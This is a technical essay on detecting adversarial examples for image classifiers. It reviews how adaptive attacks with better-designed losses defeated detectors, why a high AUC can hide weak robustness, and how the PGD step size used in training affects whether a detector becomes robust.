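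Metzen and colleagues hardened the detector by generating new adversarial images against its current version for every training batch, instead of using a fixed set. They altered each image with probability one half and drew σ at random. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried.

That result is encouraging but narrow. The budget was one eighth of the 8/255 that Yin and colleagues later used, and the test attack came from the same family as the training attack. The update also restricts the attacker, because it adds the weighted signs of the classifier's and detector's gradients and ignores their magnitudes. If the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel and σ = 0.3, the pixel moves by 0.7α − 0.3α = 0.4α in the direction given by the classifier's gradient, even if the detector's gradient is much larger. An attacker who fooled the classifier first and then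 targeted the detector would follow a different path.

Metzen and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the improvement. Hardening may leave fewer perturbations that fool both networks, or it may make those perturbations irregular and hard for gradient descent to find. If the second reason is correct, the detector only looks robust. We can't determine which reason is correct from the detector's accuracy under this one attack.

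### The losses that defeated ten detection methods

Carlini and Wagner included Metzen's detector among the ten they attacked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, but they almost certainly broke the version that Metzen and colleagues had already broken, not the hardened one. They write that they trained it in the same way as a detector by Gong and colleagues, which learned from a fixed set of clean and adversarial images, and they never mention generating adversarial examples during training.

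The static version did badly even before anyone targeted it. It caught about 99% of the examples from two simple attacks, but when the examples came from a stronger attack, the best detector Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. An attack on the classifier and detector together then defeated it completely, though it had to raise the average L2 change from 0.169 to 0.227. *GAT* cites this work, among other evidence, when it counts the hardened detector among the failures, but the experiment does not support that conclusion.

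The more lasting lesson came from how Carlini and Wagner built their attacks. For detectors that are neural networks, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra output:

$$G_i(x)=\begin{cases}s_i(x) & i\le N\\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j s_j(x) & i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Here s_i is the classifier's score for class i, and D is positive when the detector flags the input. If the classifier's top score is positive, a flagged input has its highest output at N + 1. "Adversarial" is then one more class for the attack to avoid, so an ordinary attack on classifiers can be used against the classifier and detector together.

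The same construction failed against a detector that runs a randomised network many times and flags inputs on which the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the loss. The detector computes its measure of variation from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance that measure against the size of the perturbation. They dropped the merged function, drew a number of fixed copies of the random network and optimised the attack to make all of them predict the target class. With this new loss, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had kept the first loss and run the attack for longer, they might well have concluded that the detector worked.

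Fooling this randomised detector still took an average L2 change of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues treated both figures as the best earlier results, although another of the ten detectors had required 3.81 on MNIST. Their first combined attack, which got stuck, had used the merged function.

### What was wrong with the attacks on the new detectors

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that these evaluations could still overstate robustness. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of each one well below what had been claimed. One defence drops random pixels from an image and then reconstructs it. Its adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10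 under a 200-step PGD attack, but only 32% when the attack averaged its gradient over 40 random choices of dropped pixels at each step.

Tramèr and colleagues had three reasons to think the asymmetrically trained detectors would be harder to break, and at first they expected the defence to hold. The detectors were standard networks, with no component likely to make the gradients unreliable. Yin and colleagues had tested them singly and then together, using a loss designed for the whole system. Attacks without a tight limit on perturbation size also produced recognisable images of the target class, as they do on adversarially trained classifiers.

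On a closer look, they found a fault in the loss for the integrated system. With s_i for the classifier's scores and z_i for the detectors' scores, the attack on an image of class y raises

$$L(x')=\begin{cases}\max_{i\ne y}s_i(x')-s_y(x') & \text{if } f(x')=y\\ \max_{i\ne y}z_i(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line pushes the classifier into a mistake, which is what the attacker wants. The second raises the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, but the system uses only the detector for the class the classifier predicted. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a dog as a cat, the cat detector's score is −7, the deer detector's is −4, and the threshold is −5. Because the deer detector's score is higher, the attack works on that one and can raise it from −4 to −1. This increases the attack's objective, but the cat detector's score stays at −7, so the system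 still rejects the image.

The generative system picks the class with the highest detector score, but the attack on it raised the highest wrong-class score without accounting for the true class's score. If the dog detector scores 1 and the cat detector scores −4 on a dog image, a perturbation that adds 3 to both improves the attack's loss by 3, but the prediction is still "dog".

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Neither of these losses is consistent. Even an optimiser that always found the exact maximum could return an input that the system handles correctly, so no number of steps or restarts is guaranteed to fix the attack. This is the main argument against relying on longer attacks. The problem can occur even when the gradients are useful for maximising the loss, unlike gradient masking, in which the attacker has a suitable loss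 but its gradients are a poor guide to maximising it.

The tests of single detectors do not have this fault. Those attacks raised the score of the detector under test, and higher scores for perturbed images lower that detector's AUC.

### One target class at a time

An obvious repair is to fool the classifier and then raise the score of the detector for whatever class it now predicts. Tramèr and colleagues considered this and disliked it. The classifier's prediction can switch from "cat" to "deer" partway through, and the work already done on the cat detector is then wasted. They fixed a target class t in advance instead:

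$$L_t(x')=s_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}s_i(x'),\qquad L(x',t)=\begin{cases}L_t(x') & \text{if } L_t(x')<\kappa\\ z_t(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To make a picture of a dog pass as "cat", the attack first raises the classifier's score for "cat" until it leads every other class by a small margin κ. Then it raises only the cat detector's score. If the classifier's margin falls below κ, the attack goes back to raising the classifier's score for "cat" until the margin is restored. It takes no steps to raise the margin above κ, because the system doesn't use the classifier's confidence.

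The multi-targeted attack runs 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result, since any wrong answer will do for the attacker. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and reported that, on ordinary classifiers, it often needed fewer steps than other versions of PGD.

For the generative system, the detectors' scores also take the place of the classifier's:

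$$L_t(x')=z_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x').$$

Until the target detector has the highest score, the attack raises that score and lowers the highest competing score, usually the true class's. After that, it raises the target's score towards the threshold. In the earlier example, adding 3 to both scores would no longer help the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues ran both attacks on the CIFAR-10 detectors that Yin and colleagues had released. The attacks used the same L∞ budget as training, 8/255, and the detectors rejected 5% of clean images.

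| System | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The integrated system lost nearly two thirds of its robust accuracy, and the generative system a third.

Tramèr and colleagues note that the generative system's 37% is below what full PGD adversarial training gives an ordinary classifier. Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 44.03% with their multi-targeted attack at the same budget. That classifier cannot reject inputs, so it has to answer correctly every time, while the generative system gets credit for every adversarial input it rejects. The gap between the two figures therefore understates how much less robust the generative system is.

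### How much of the drop comes from the objective

The new attack also used far more computation than the old one. Yin and colleagues had attacked the complete CIFAR-10 systems with 20 steps of 2/255, while the new attack used nine runs of 100 steps, or 900 steps per image. Tramèr and colleagues do not report how well the original losses would have worked with 900 steps, so their comparison does not strictly separate the effect of the better objective from that of the longer search.

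The indirect evidence still points to the attack's objective. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and added 10 random restarts, robust accuracy fell by only about one more point. In the tests of single detectors, the AUC also changed little between attacks of 20 steps and attacks of 500. The number of steps therefore seems unlikely to explain a drop of 18 or 19 points in the complete systems.

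Results on classifiers suggest how much the choice of loss usually matters. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares PGD runs that use a single loss with runs that switch between losses. A loss based on the difference between class scores was the most reliable single choice on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models, and no loss was dependable by itself. Adding cross-entropy to a run with a score-difference loss lowered robust accuracy by a little over one point on average. For the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the multi-targeted attack lowered robust accuracy to about three points below the published figure of 47.04%.

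Changing the loss can have a much larger effect, as Croce and Hein found for a classifier on which cross-entropy failed altogether. But when a classifier has usable gradients, all the common losses are designed to produce a wrong prediction, so choosing a better one improves the attack only slightly. The original attacks on the detectors were partly optimized for something other than the attacker's goal, so correcting them could improve them more.

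### The robustness that remained

Neither system's score fell to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could push the scores much lower, for four reasons. The defence is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. Its detectors respond to recognisable features, as other robust models do. The researchers' attacks are also simple, which makes coding errors and wasted perturbation less likely. Finally, the extra steps and restarts had hardly any effect.

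The first two reasons are weak because both were just as true when robust accuracy stood at 30% and 55%, and they had led the same researchers to expect those figures to hold. The other two are better because they concern the new attack. Repeating an attack with more steps is a sensible check once the attack's objective matches the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues concede that their evaluation is empirical and does not prove a lower limit on accuracy. One exercise they leave to the reader is to see whether accuracy can go lower, "especially for the generative classifier".

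They also suggest a change to the training. Because asymmetrical adversarial training never asks the cat detector to give high scores to altered pictures of cats, an attacker facing the generative system can lower the true class's score while raising another. Tramèr and colleagues propose training all the detectors adversarially on every input. In the notation of the original objective, the term for clean in-class images would become

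$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}-\log d_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The detector would then have to keep accepting a cat under the worst allowed perturbation, while still rejecting a dog that an attacker has altered to look like a cat. This is harder, and clean accuracy might fall. Tramèr and colleagues did not train such a system, so the benefit is a conjecture. Such training would mainly help the generative system, because in the integrated system the true class's detector isn't used once the classifier has misclassified the input.

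Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Yin and colleagues added a footnote to the abstract in the later version of their paper, *GAT*, referring readers to Tramèr and colleagues for "a thorough evaluation of the proposed method". They kept their original losses and results, but they removed a sentence from the section on testing single detectors. That sentence, in the conference version, said that an adversary with "much stronger configurations" cannot significantly reduce a well-trained detector's performance.

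### How a high AUC can hide a weak system

An AUC of 0.92 seems inconsistent with a system that stops only 11% of attacks. Yin and colleagues preferred the AUC because they found it more stable than rates measured at a single threshold. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had instead advised researchers to report, at a minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs.

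A simple model shows how much the choice of measure matters. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that a detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, and nobody has shown that the real scores do. Let the scores of perturbed out-of-class images have mean 0 and those of clean in-class images have mean μ, both with variance 1. The difference between a random clean score and a random perturbed score then has mean μ and variance 2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

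$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A threshold of T = μ − 1.645 rejects 5% of clean images, and a fraction Φ(1.645 − μ) of perturbed images score above it.

For the airplane detector, whose AUC was 0.9234 under the training attack, μ is 2.02 and the threshold is 0.375. About 35% of perturbed images score above the threshold and pass. The table below shows the same calculation for the best and worst of the ten detectors, with a stricter limit on clean rejections in the last column.

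| Detector | Measured AUC | μ | Attacks accepted at 5% clean rejection | Attacks accepted at 1% clean rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.9553 | 2.40 | 22% | 47% |
| Airplane | 0.9234 | 2.02 | 35% | 62% |
| Cat | 0.7893 | 1.14 | 69% | 88% |

The AUC is high because the detector scores the clean image above the perturbed one in most pairs. But a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images has to be near the bottom of their range of scores, where many perturbed images also fall.

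The 500-step attack lowered the airplane detector's AUC to 0.9203, which in the model raises the share of accepted attacks from 35% to between 36% and 37%. The detector withstands the longer attack about as well as the shorter one, but it accepts more than a third of the attacks in both cases.

An attacker can also choose among nine wrong classes. In the model, attacking the cat detector with every picture that isn't a cat would succeed 69% of the time, so at most 31% of those pictures are safe. The safe share shrinks further if some of the rest can pass as a bird or a deer. If each of the nine detectors accepted 35% of attacks, independently of the others, only about 2% of pictures would resist all nine attempts. That figure would be higher if the detectors tended to fail on the same pictures.

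The integrated system's measured 11% is roughly what we would expect from this reasoning. The comparison is inexact because the real system used one threshold for all ten detectors instead of a separate 5% limit for each, and an attack also had to fool the classifier.

### What each side gets right

Tramèr and colleagues did not contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that longer PGD runs barely lower a single detector's score, because they attacked the complete systems and published no new AUCs. They reported results only for CIFAR-10, so their results don't cover the much stronger MNIST detectors. The robustness they measured also exceeds that of an ordinary classifier, which PGD at 8/255 can usually fool on almost every image.

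Tramèr and colleagues are right about the figure a user of the system would care about, which is how often a wrong answer gets through. The original evaluation was too favourable on that measure by 18 or 19 points, and the step-count tests could not have revealed this. They found it without a new kind of attack. The single-detector test already aimed at one class with a suitable objective. The multi-targeted attack on the integrated system does much the same for each of the nine wrong classes, but also requires the classifier to err, and then counts the images for which all nine attempts fail.

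## How training step size affects whether a detector becomes robust

The claim that a detector resists stronger attacks applies only to detectors trained with a well-configured PGD attack. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, the step size α determined whether the claim held. Doubling α produced a detector that appeared more robust than the one trained with the smaller step under one attack, but far less robust under another.

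Large training steps could make the detector less robust in two ways. PGD may jump over the perturbations that raise the detector's score most, so the detector never trains on them. The perturbed images may also contain easily recognised noise, which the detector can learn to spot while largely ignoring what the picture shows. Both explanations could be true, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

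### Two detectors that differ in their training step

Yin and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 airplane detectors with a budget of 2/255 and ten PGD steps per image, using a step size of 0.5/255 for one and 1.0/255 for the other. They then attacked both with two PGD settings at the same budget. Reach is again the number of steps times the step size, divided by the budget.

| Test attack | Reach | AUC, trained with steps of 0.5/255 | AUC, trained with steps of 1.0/255 |
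|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 2.5 | 0.9866 | 0.9965 |
| 40 steps of 0.1/255 | 2 | 0.9892 | 0.8848 |

The first detector ranks 1.34% of pairs wrongly under the ten-step attack and 1.08% under the forty-step attack, so the smaller steps make the attack slightly weaker against it. The second detector's error rate rises about 33-fold, from 0.35% to 11.52%. A developer who tested only with ten steps of 0.5/255 would have picked the second detector, which is much less robust to the forty-step attack.

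The second detector had already shown signs of trouble during training. Its AUC on perturbed training images reached 1.0 in fewer than 100 weight updates. At about 30 perturbed images per update, it had trained on roughly 3,000 of them, a fifteenth of the out-of-class training set. That would be remarkably fast for a detector learning to separate airplanes from everything else under attack. Its AUC on clean test images also dropped to around 0.95 and never recovered, whereas a detector that Yin and colleagues trained successfully at the same budget had a final clean-image AUC of 0.9981.

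These figures are hard to reconcile with a working attack. PGD is supposed to raise the detector's score on pictures of other classes, making them harder to tell from airplanes. If it does, the AUC under attack can't exceed the AUC on clean images. Yet the second detector had an AUC of 0.9965 under the ten-step attack and only about 0.95 on clean test images. If both figures describe the same stage of training, the attack lowered the scores it was meant to raise. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the clean AUC of the exact version in the table, but the gap is large.

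With a clean AUC of 0.95, the detector ranks about 5% of pairs in the wrong order before any attack. The forty-step attack adds another 6 or 7 percentage points. The second detector may be weaker than its AUC of 0.8848 indicates, because that figure comes from a single attack with small steps and nobody has published results for a longer one.

### How large steps miss the worst perturbation

The L∞ version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves a pixel by the full step size α, even where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel with a budget of 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, and the detector's score changes with the pixel's offset δ as −(δ − 1.3)². The score is highest at δ = 1.3, which is inside the budget.

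With a step size of 1.0, the pixel moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2. The peak lies between 1 and 2, so the pixel steps back to 1 and keeps alternating between those two values.

| Attack | Offsets visited | Final offset | Distance below the peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 1.0 | 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 1.5, … | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 40 steps of 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.3, then no further movement | 1.3 | 0 |

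More steps of 1.0 would not help, because the pixel would keep jumping over the peak. Even a slightly weak attack matters during training, because each weight update lowers the score at the point where PGD stopped, which here is an offset of 2. The update does not directly lower the higher score at 1.3, which a later attack with steps of 0.1 can find.

The same limitation restricts an attack on 3,072 values to a grid. If PGD starts from the original image, steps of 1.0 allow each value only five offsets within a budget of 2, while steps of 0.5 allow nine and steps of 0.1 allow 41. The two finer grids contain every point on the coarsest one, so attacks with smaller steps can reach every perturbation that the attack with steps of 1.0 can reach, plus points in between. A random start would shift the grid without changing its spacing.

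PGD also cycles on real networks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed-step attacks on robust classifiers often fall into cycles, frequently of length two. It also notes that when the loss peaks inside the budget, a fixed step may never converge, while a shrinking step would. But all the cycles it observed were on the boundary of the box, so the one-pixel example might seem irrelevant.

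A perturbation can keep changing after it reaches the boundary, because it is on the boundary as soon as any one value reaches its limit, and the others can still move. For one CIFAR-10 classifier caught in a two-step cycle, Doldo and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. If a fraction p of the signs flip at each step, that similarity equals 1 − 2p, so p is about 0.15. A value whose sign never flips must be at a limit, or it would keep moving and break the cycle. By this calculation, around 85% of the values were stuck at a limit and the other 15%, about 460 values, were moving back and forth.

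However, these are attacks on finished classifiers. Overshooting could produce a failure as large as the one in the detector experiment only if the score changes sharply within a single brightness level. Smoothness makes such sharp changes less likely, since lowering the score at offsets of 1 and 2 should also lower it at 1.3. But training with large steps may create them, because it penalises high scores only on the grid. Nobody has measured whether this happened in the failed detector.

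### A shortcut that the training objective allows

Yin and colleagues explained the failure differently, writing that images perturbed with a large step are "essentially noise images" and that these and natural images "live in two easily separable spaces". Training on the perturbed images therefore does not improve performance on natural images or adversarial examples. The final version of the paper, *GAT*, keeps the table and the description of the training run but omits this explanation.

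The explanation is plausible because the objective perturbs only out-of-class images. The rest of the argument is inference, as Yin and colleagues did not test it. In an airplane detector's training, every image with PGD noise belongs to another class and every image without it is an airplane. The detector might learn to score images by what they show, or it might learn only to check for noise, which is enough to classify the training images correctly.

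| Image | Used in training? | Score from content | Score from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Perturbed ship | Yes | −4 | −4 |
| Clean ship | No | −4 | 4 |

Both rules have the same training loss, about 0.018 per image, and differ only on the clean ship. Unlike the detector, an adversarially trained classifier can't use the presence of noise alone to identify the correct class, because PGD perturbs the images of every class.

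An exact inner maximisation would rule out the noise rule. The budget allows a perturbation of zero, and under the noise rule an unperturbed ship gets a score of 4, so the attack would leave the image unchanged and the loss would be high. PGD with large steps has trouble doing this because its first step moves every value with a nonzero gradient by a full level, and returning to the original image would require all of them to reverse together. Smaller steps can add much fainter noise and return to the original image by reducing the score. The shortcut and the overshooting may therefore depend on each other, since the detector may be able to rely on noise only because the attack cannot keep it faint.

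The clean AUC fits a partial version of this account. A detector that responded only to noise would rank clean airplanes and clean ships in random order, for an AUC of 0.5. The actual AUC of about 0.95 suggests that the detector kept most of its original ability to recognize airplanes, which came from the accurate classifier it was initially part of.

The detectors with a budget of 8/255 still became robust with steps of 0.5/255, even though they trained on perturbations up to four times as large, which should be easier to notice. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation. If noise is the problem, its pattern must matter more than its size. Large steps leave each value on one of a few widely spaced levels, and a network might pick up that regularity, but this too is a guess.

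### Whether the usual step for classifiers fails for detectors

In an earlier version of the paper, Yin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the step size Mądry and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 classifier "would not induce robustness to our detectors". They cite the experiment with the two airplane detectors as evidence, but that experiment didn't use Mądry's setting.

Mądry and colleagues trained with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, so each step was a quarter of the budget. In the detector experiment, training worked with steps of a quarter of the budget and failed with steps of half the budget.

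| Model | Budget | Training attack | Step as share of budget | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | L∞, 8/255 | 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 6% | 2.5 | Robust |
| Detectors | L2, 80/255 | 20 steps of 10/255 | 12.5% | 2.5 | Robust |
| Detector | L∞, 2/255 | 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 25% | 2.5 | Robust |
| Detector | L∞, 2/255 | 10 steps of 1.0/255 | 50% | 5 | Not robust |
| Detector | L∞, 8/255 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 25% | 1.75 | No published figures |
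| Classifier of Mądry and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 7 steps of 2/255 | 25% | 1.75 | Robust |

"Robust" here means that the AUC or accuracy held up when the PGD settings changed, as in the earlier tests. The MNIST and Restricted ImageNet detectors trained with even smaller steps, between 2% and 5% of the perturbation budget.

The claim could still be true. Mądry's step of 2/255 is twice as large in absolute terms as the one that failed, so it should fail as well if the danger comes from jumping over peaks with a fixed width in brightness levels. But it might work if the danger depends on how finely the attack can search its allowed region, because then the step's ratio to the budget matters. Yin and colleagues may have trained such a detector without publishing the result. *GAT* drops the sentence but still refers readers to the same experiment for the effects of step size.

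A fully trained 8/255 detector was almost exactly as robust to 20 steps of 2/255 as to its own training attack, but this is little evidence about the effect of large steps during training, because that detector's weights were fixed. A detector in training can adapt to whatever weakness the large steps have, as the failed detector seems to have done within its first 100 updates.

A common rule for choosing the step size nearly explains the pattern. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) gives it as α = 2.5ε/K for an attack of K steps, the default in a software package from Mądry's laboratory. The rule keeps the reach at 2.5, enough to cross the box from one side to the other with some movement to spare. All three successful detector settings in the table match the rule exactly, and the failed setting uses twice the step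 size it recommends. However, because the recommended step size depends on K, it equals a quarter of the budget only when K is 10.

Recent work on classifiers mostly takes for granted a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget. *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained with ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255 and applied the same setting to every method it compared. That is fair to the methods but can't show whether the step size was a good choice. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a quarter of the budget in its test attacks and describes this as consistent with common practice. A convention that works for classifiers is weak evidence about detectors, because the two differ in what they can learn from noise.

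Training steps can be too small as well as too large. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) attacked classifiers of network traffic with ten PGD steps, and the attack grew steadily stronger as the step size increased from 0.005 to 0.10. With only ten steps, the smallest step sizes could not make the perturbation large enough. A developer who reduces the training step size without adding steps may therefore train the detector on weak perturbations.

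"Step size" can also mean the learning rate, which scales each weight update, rather than the size of the step that moves the image. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies the learning rate and proves that even for a simple linear model with exact worst-case perturbations, there are datasets on which the adversarial loss rises repeatedly, however long training continues. Uneven progress in adversarial training therefore doesn't prove that the attack is badly configured. The failed detector, by contrast, immediately scored perfectly on its training attack.

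### Similar failures in classifier training

Developers of robust classifiers had seen this kind of failure before, mainly with single-step attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described one form in 2016 and called it label leaking. Their classifiers, trained on single-step adversarial examples, were more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation in one simple, predictable operation, and the network learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The remedy was to compute the perturbation without the correct label.

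The failed detector has the same symptom, a higher AUC on perturbed images than on clean ones. But a classifier has to extract the label from the pattern of the noise, while a detector under the asymmetrical objective only has to detect that noise is present. That may be why a ten-step attack was not enough protection. Hiding the label from the attack wouldn't help either, because the choice of which images to perturb already reveals the label.

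Single-step training attracted new interest in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that a random start could make it nearly as effective as PGD training for classifiers, at much lower cost. As Goodwin and colleagues set it out, the method draws a random perturbation δ₀ from the allowed box, takes one sign step and clips the result:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

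Wong and colleagues also found that the method fails when the step is too large. The classifier still handles single-step examples but loses its robustness to PGD, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues is an extreme example.

To see how a larger step changes these training examples, suppose each value of δ₀ is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and no gradient is exactly zero.

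| Step size | Share of values that end at the limit | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 50% | 0.75ε |
| 1.25ε | 62.5% | 0.86ε |
| 2ε | 100% | ε |

With a step size of 2ε, every value in the perturbation ends at either +ε or −ε, wherever it started. The random start can then affect the finished perturbation only through the gradient, so it no longer provides the variety it was supposed to.

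Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in 2020 that the random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. A single step uses the gradient at one point to predict the loss across the whole budget, and that prediction is more accurate over short distances. In their account, catastrophic overfitting occurs when the loss becomes so curved within the budget that the gradient no longer predicts it well. They proposed a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues prevented catastrophic overfitting without making the perturbations smaller, by adding stronger noise before the step and leaving out the final clipping. Their result suggests that perturbation size isn't the whole explanation.

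Neither account applies directly to a ten-step attack, which computes a new gradient after each step. But with a budget of 2 and a step size of 1, PGD can move from the original image to the edge of the box in two steps. The other eight steps can only move values back and forth by whole levels. In this respect, the attack used to train the failed detector was closer to a two-step attack than you would expect from its ten steps.

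Classifiers that undergo catastrophic overfitting generally stay accurate on clean images, which is one reason the collapse can go unnoticed. The detector's performance on clean images, however, fell immediately. This difference would be explained if the detector had learned to recognise ships only by the noise, which clean images lack. It is perhaps the best evidence for the noise explanation, although it is indirect.

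A large training step isn't always harmful. Goodwin and colleagues trained classifiers in the L2 norm with one step of 1.5ε from a random start. On CIFAR-10 with two processors, this took 2.9 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for seven-step PGD. The one-step classifiers were far more robust than an ordinary network. Compared with the seven-step classifiers, they were somewhat more accurate under small perturbations and less accurate under large ones. The L2 update scales the whole gradient, so input values with small gradients hardly move and the perturbation doesn't fall on a grid. Results for one norm may therefore be of little use in choosing the step size for another.

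### Measuring whether the attack has converged

The comparisons so far judge the training attack by the model it produces. A more direct method is to check whether the attack has reached a maximum at all. Yisen Wang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2019, the first-order stationary condition. For a perturbed image xᵗ in the L∞ box B around the original x, with g the gradient of the loss at xᵗ, it is

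$$c(x^t)=\max_{x'\in B}\,\langle x'-x^t,\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^t-x,\,g\rangle.$$

The expression measures how much more loss the attack could gain by moving anywhere in the box if the loss kept its present slope. The best move would take every input value to the limit in the direction of its gradient, which gives the term ε‖g‖₁. The second term subtracts what the attack has already gained in that direction. The result is zero when each input value either has no slope or is already at the correct limit, and a larger result means poorer convergence.

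In the one-pixel example, the slope at offset δ is 2(1.3 − δ). The convergence measure c starts at 2 × 2.6 = 5.2. It is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 at an offset of 1, and 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 1.4 = 5.6 at an offset of 2. With steps of 1.0, the offset alternates between 1 and 2, so c alternates between 0.6 and 5.6. After ten steps c is 5.6, so by this measure the attack is no closer to convergence than when it began, even though the score has risen. Ten steps of 0.5 end with c at 0.6, and forty steps of 0.1 end with c at zero.

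Wang, Ma and colleagues argued that training needs well-converged perturbations mainly in its later stages and that rougher ones are enough at the start. That advice may be risky for detectors, since the one that failed went wrong within its first 100 updates. It is unknown whether switching to smaller steps at that point would have fixed it.

The measure c can mislead when it is computed from a detector's training loss, −log(1 − d). The gradient of this loss equals the detector's output d times the gradient of the raw score, and d is close to zero when the detector confidently rejects an image (about 0.00005 at a raw score of −10). The value of c is then tiny wherever PGD stopped, so an attack that failed completely looks as if it converged perfectly. Computing c from the raw score avoids this, but even then a value of zero shows only that the attack found a stationary point, which may be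 much lower than the true maximum.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

The published comparison doubles the step size but keeps ten steps, so it also doubles the total distance the steps can cover, from 2.5 to 5 times the budget. Training two more detectors at a budget of 2/255, one with 20 steps of 0.5/255 and the other with five steps of 1.0/255, would separate the two effects. If the larger step size causes the failure, only the second detector should fail.

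To test whether the step's absolute size or its size relative to the budget matters, a researcher could train detectors at a budget of 8/255 with steps of 1, 2 and 4 levels. If any step of a full level is too large, all three detectors should fail. If the limit is between a quarter and a half of the budget, only the detector trained with 4-level steps should fail. Using seven steps of 2 levels would also test the claim about Mądry's setting, which has not yet been tested with published figures.

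Distinguishing overshooting from the noise shortcut requires changing the training data while keeping the ten steps of 1.0/255. The researcher would add unperturbed pictures of other classes to the images that the detector must reject, so that the absence of noise no longer identifies an airplane. Half of the airplane pictures would receive perturbations that PGD had computed for other images in the batch, so that the presence of noise no longer rules out an airplane. If the detector then withstood 40 steps of 0.1/255, the shortcut would be the main cause. If its clean AUC recovered but the small steps still defeated it, overshooting would be the better explanation. Another detector could train on the original data with a few steps of 0.1/255 at the end of each attack, which would remove most of the overshooting but leave the noise shortcut in place.

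A researcher would need to test each detector against the same attacks, with both large and small steps, and report each detector's clean AUC at the same point in training. Recording the share of images whose score the attack lowers would also help, because it immediately shows when an attack has failed. The original result rests on one class and, as far as the paper reports, one training run for each step size, so repeating the experiment with several random seeds and all ten classes would show whether that result was typical.

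Yin and colleagues chose which version of each CIFAR-10 detector to keep by its performance on the test set. If that selection uses an attack with large steps, it will favour versions that withstand only large-step attacks. Selecting with a small-step attack on separate images would avoid this, and might turn up an early version of the failed detector that was still robust.

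## What an unchanged score under more or larger steps shows

A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe. The robust accuracy that an attack measures is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Suppose PGD counts an input as broken if any step so far has broken it. Let A_N be the robust accuracy after N steps, A_∞ the figure the same attack would reach if it ran forever, and A* the true figure, which depends on whether any allowed perturbation works. The error in the measured figure is then

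$$A_N-A^*=(A_N-A_\infty)+(A_\infty-A^*).$$

If the score barely changes between 100 steps and 1,000, running PGD for even longer would probably not lower it much. A stronger attack could still lower it a lot, because PGD may have stopped at local maxima where the loss is low, its gradients may be zero, or its objective may differ from the attacker's goal. A lower score would prove that the earlier figure was too high, but an unchanged score is evidence of robustness only if the extra steps had a good chance of finding successful attacks that the earlier steps missed.

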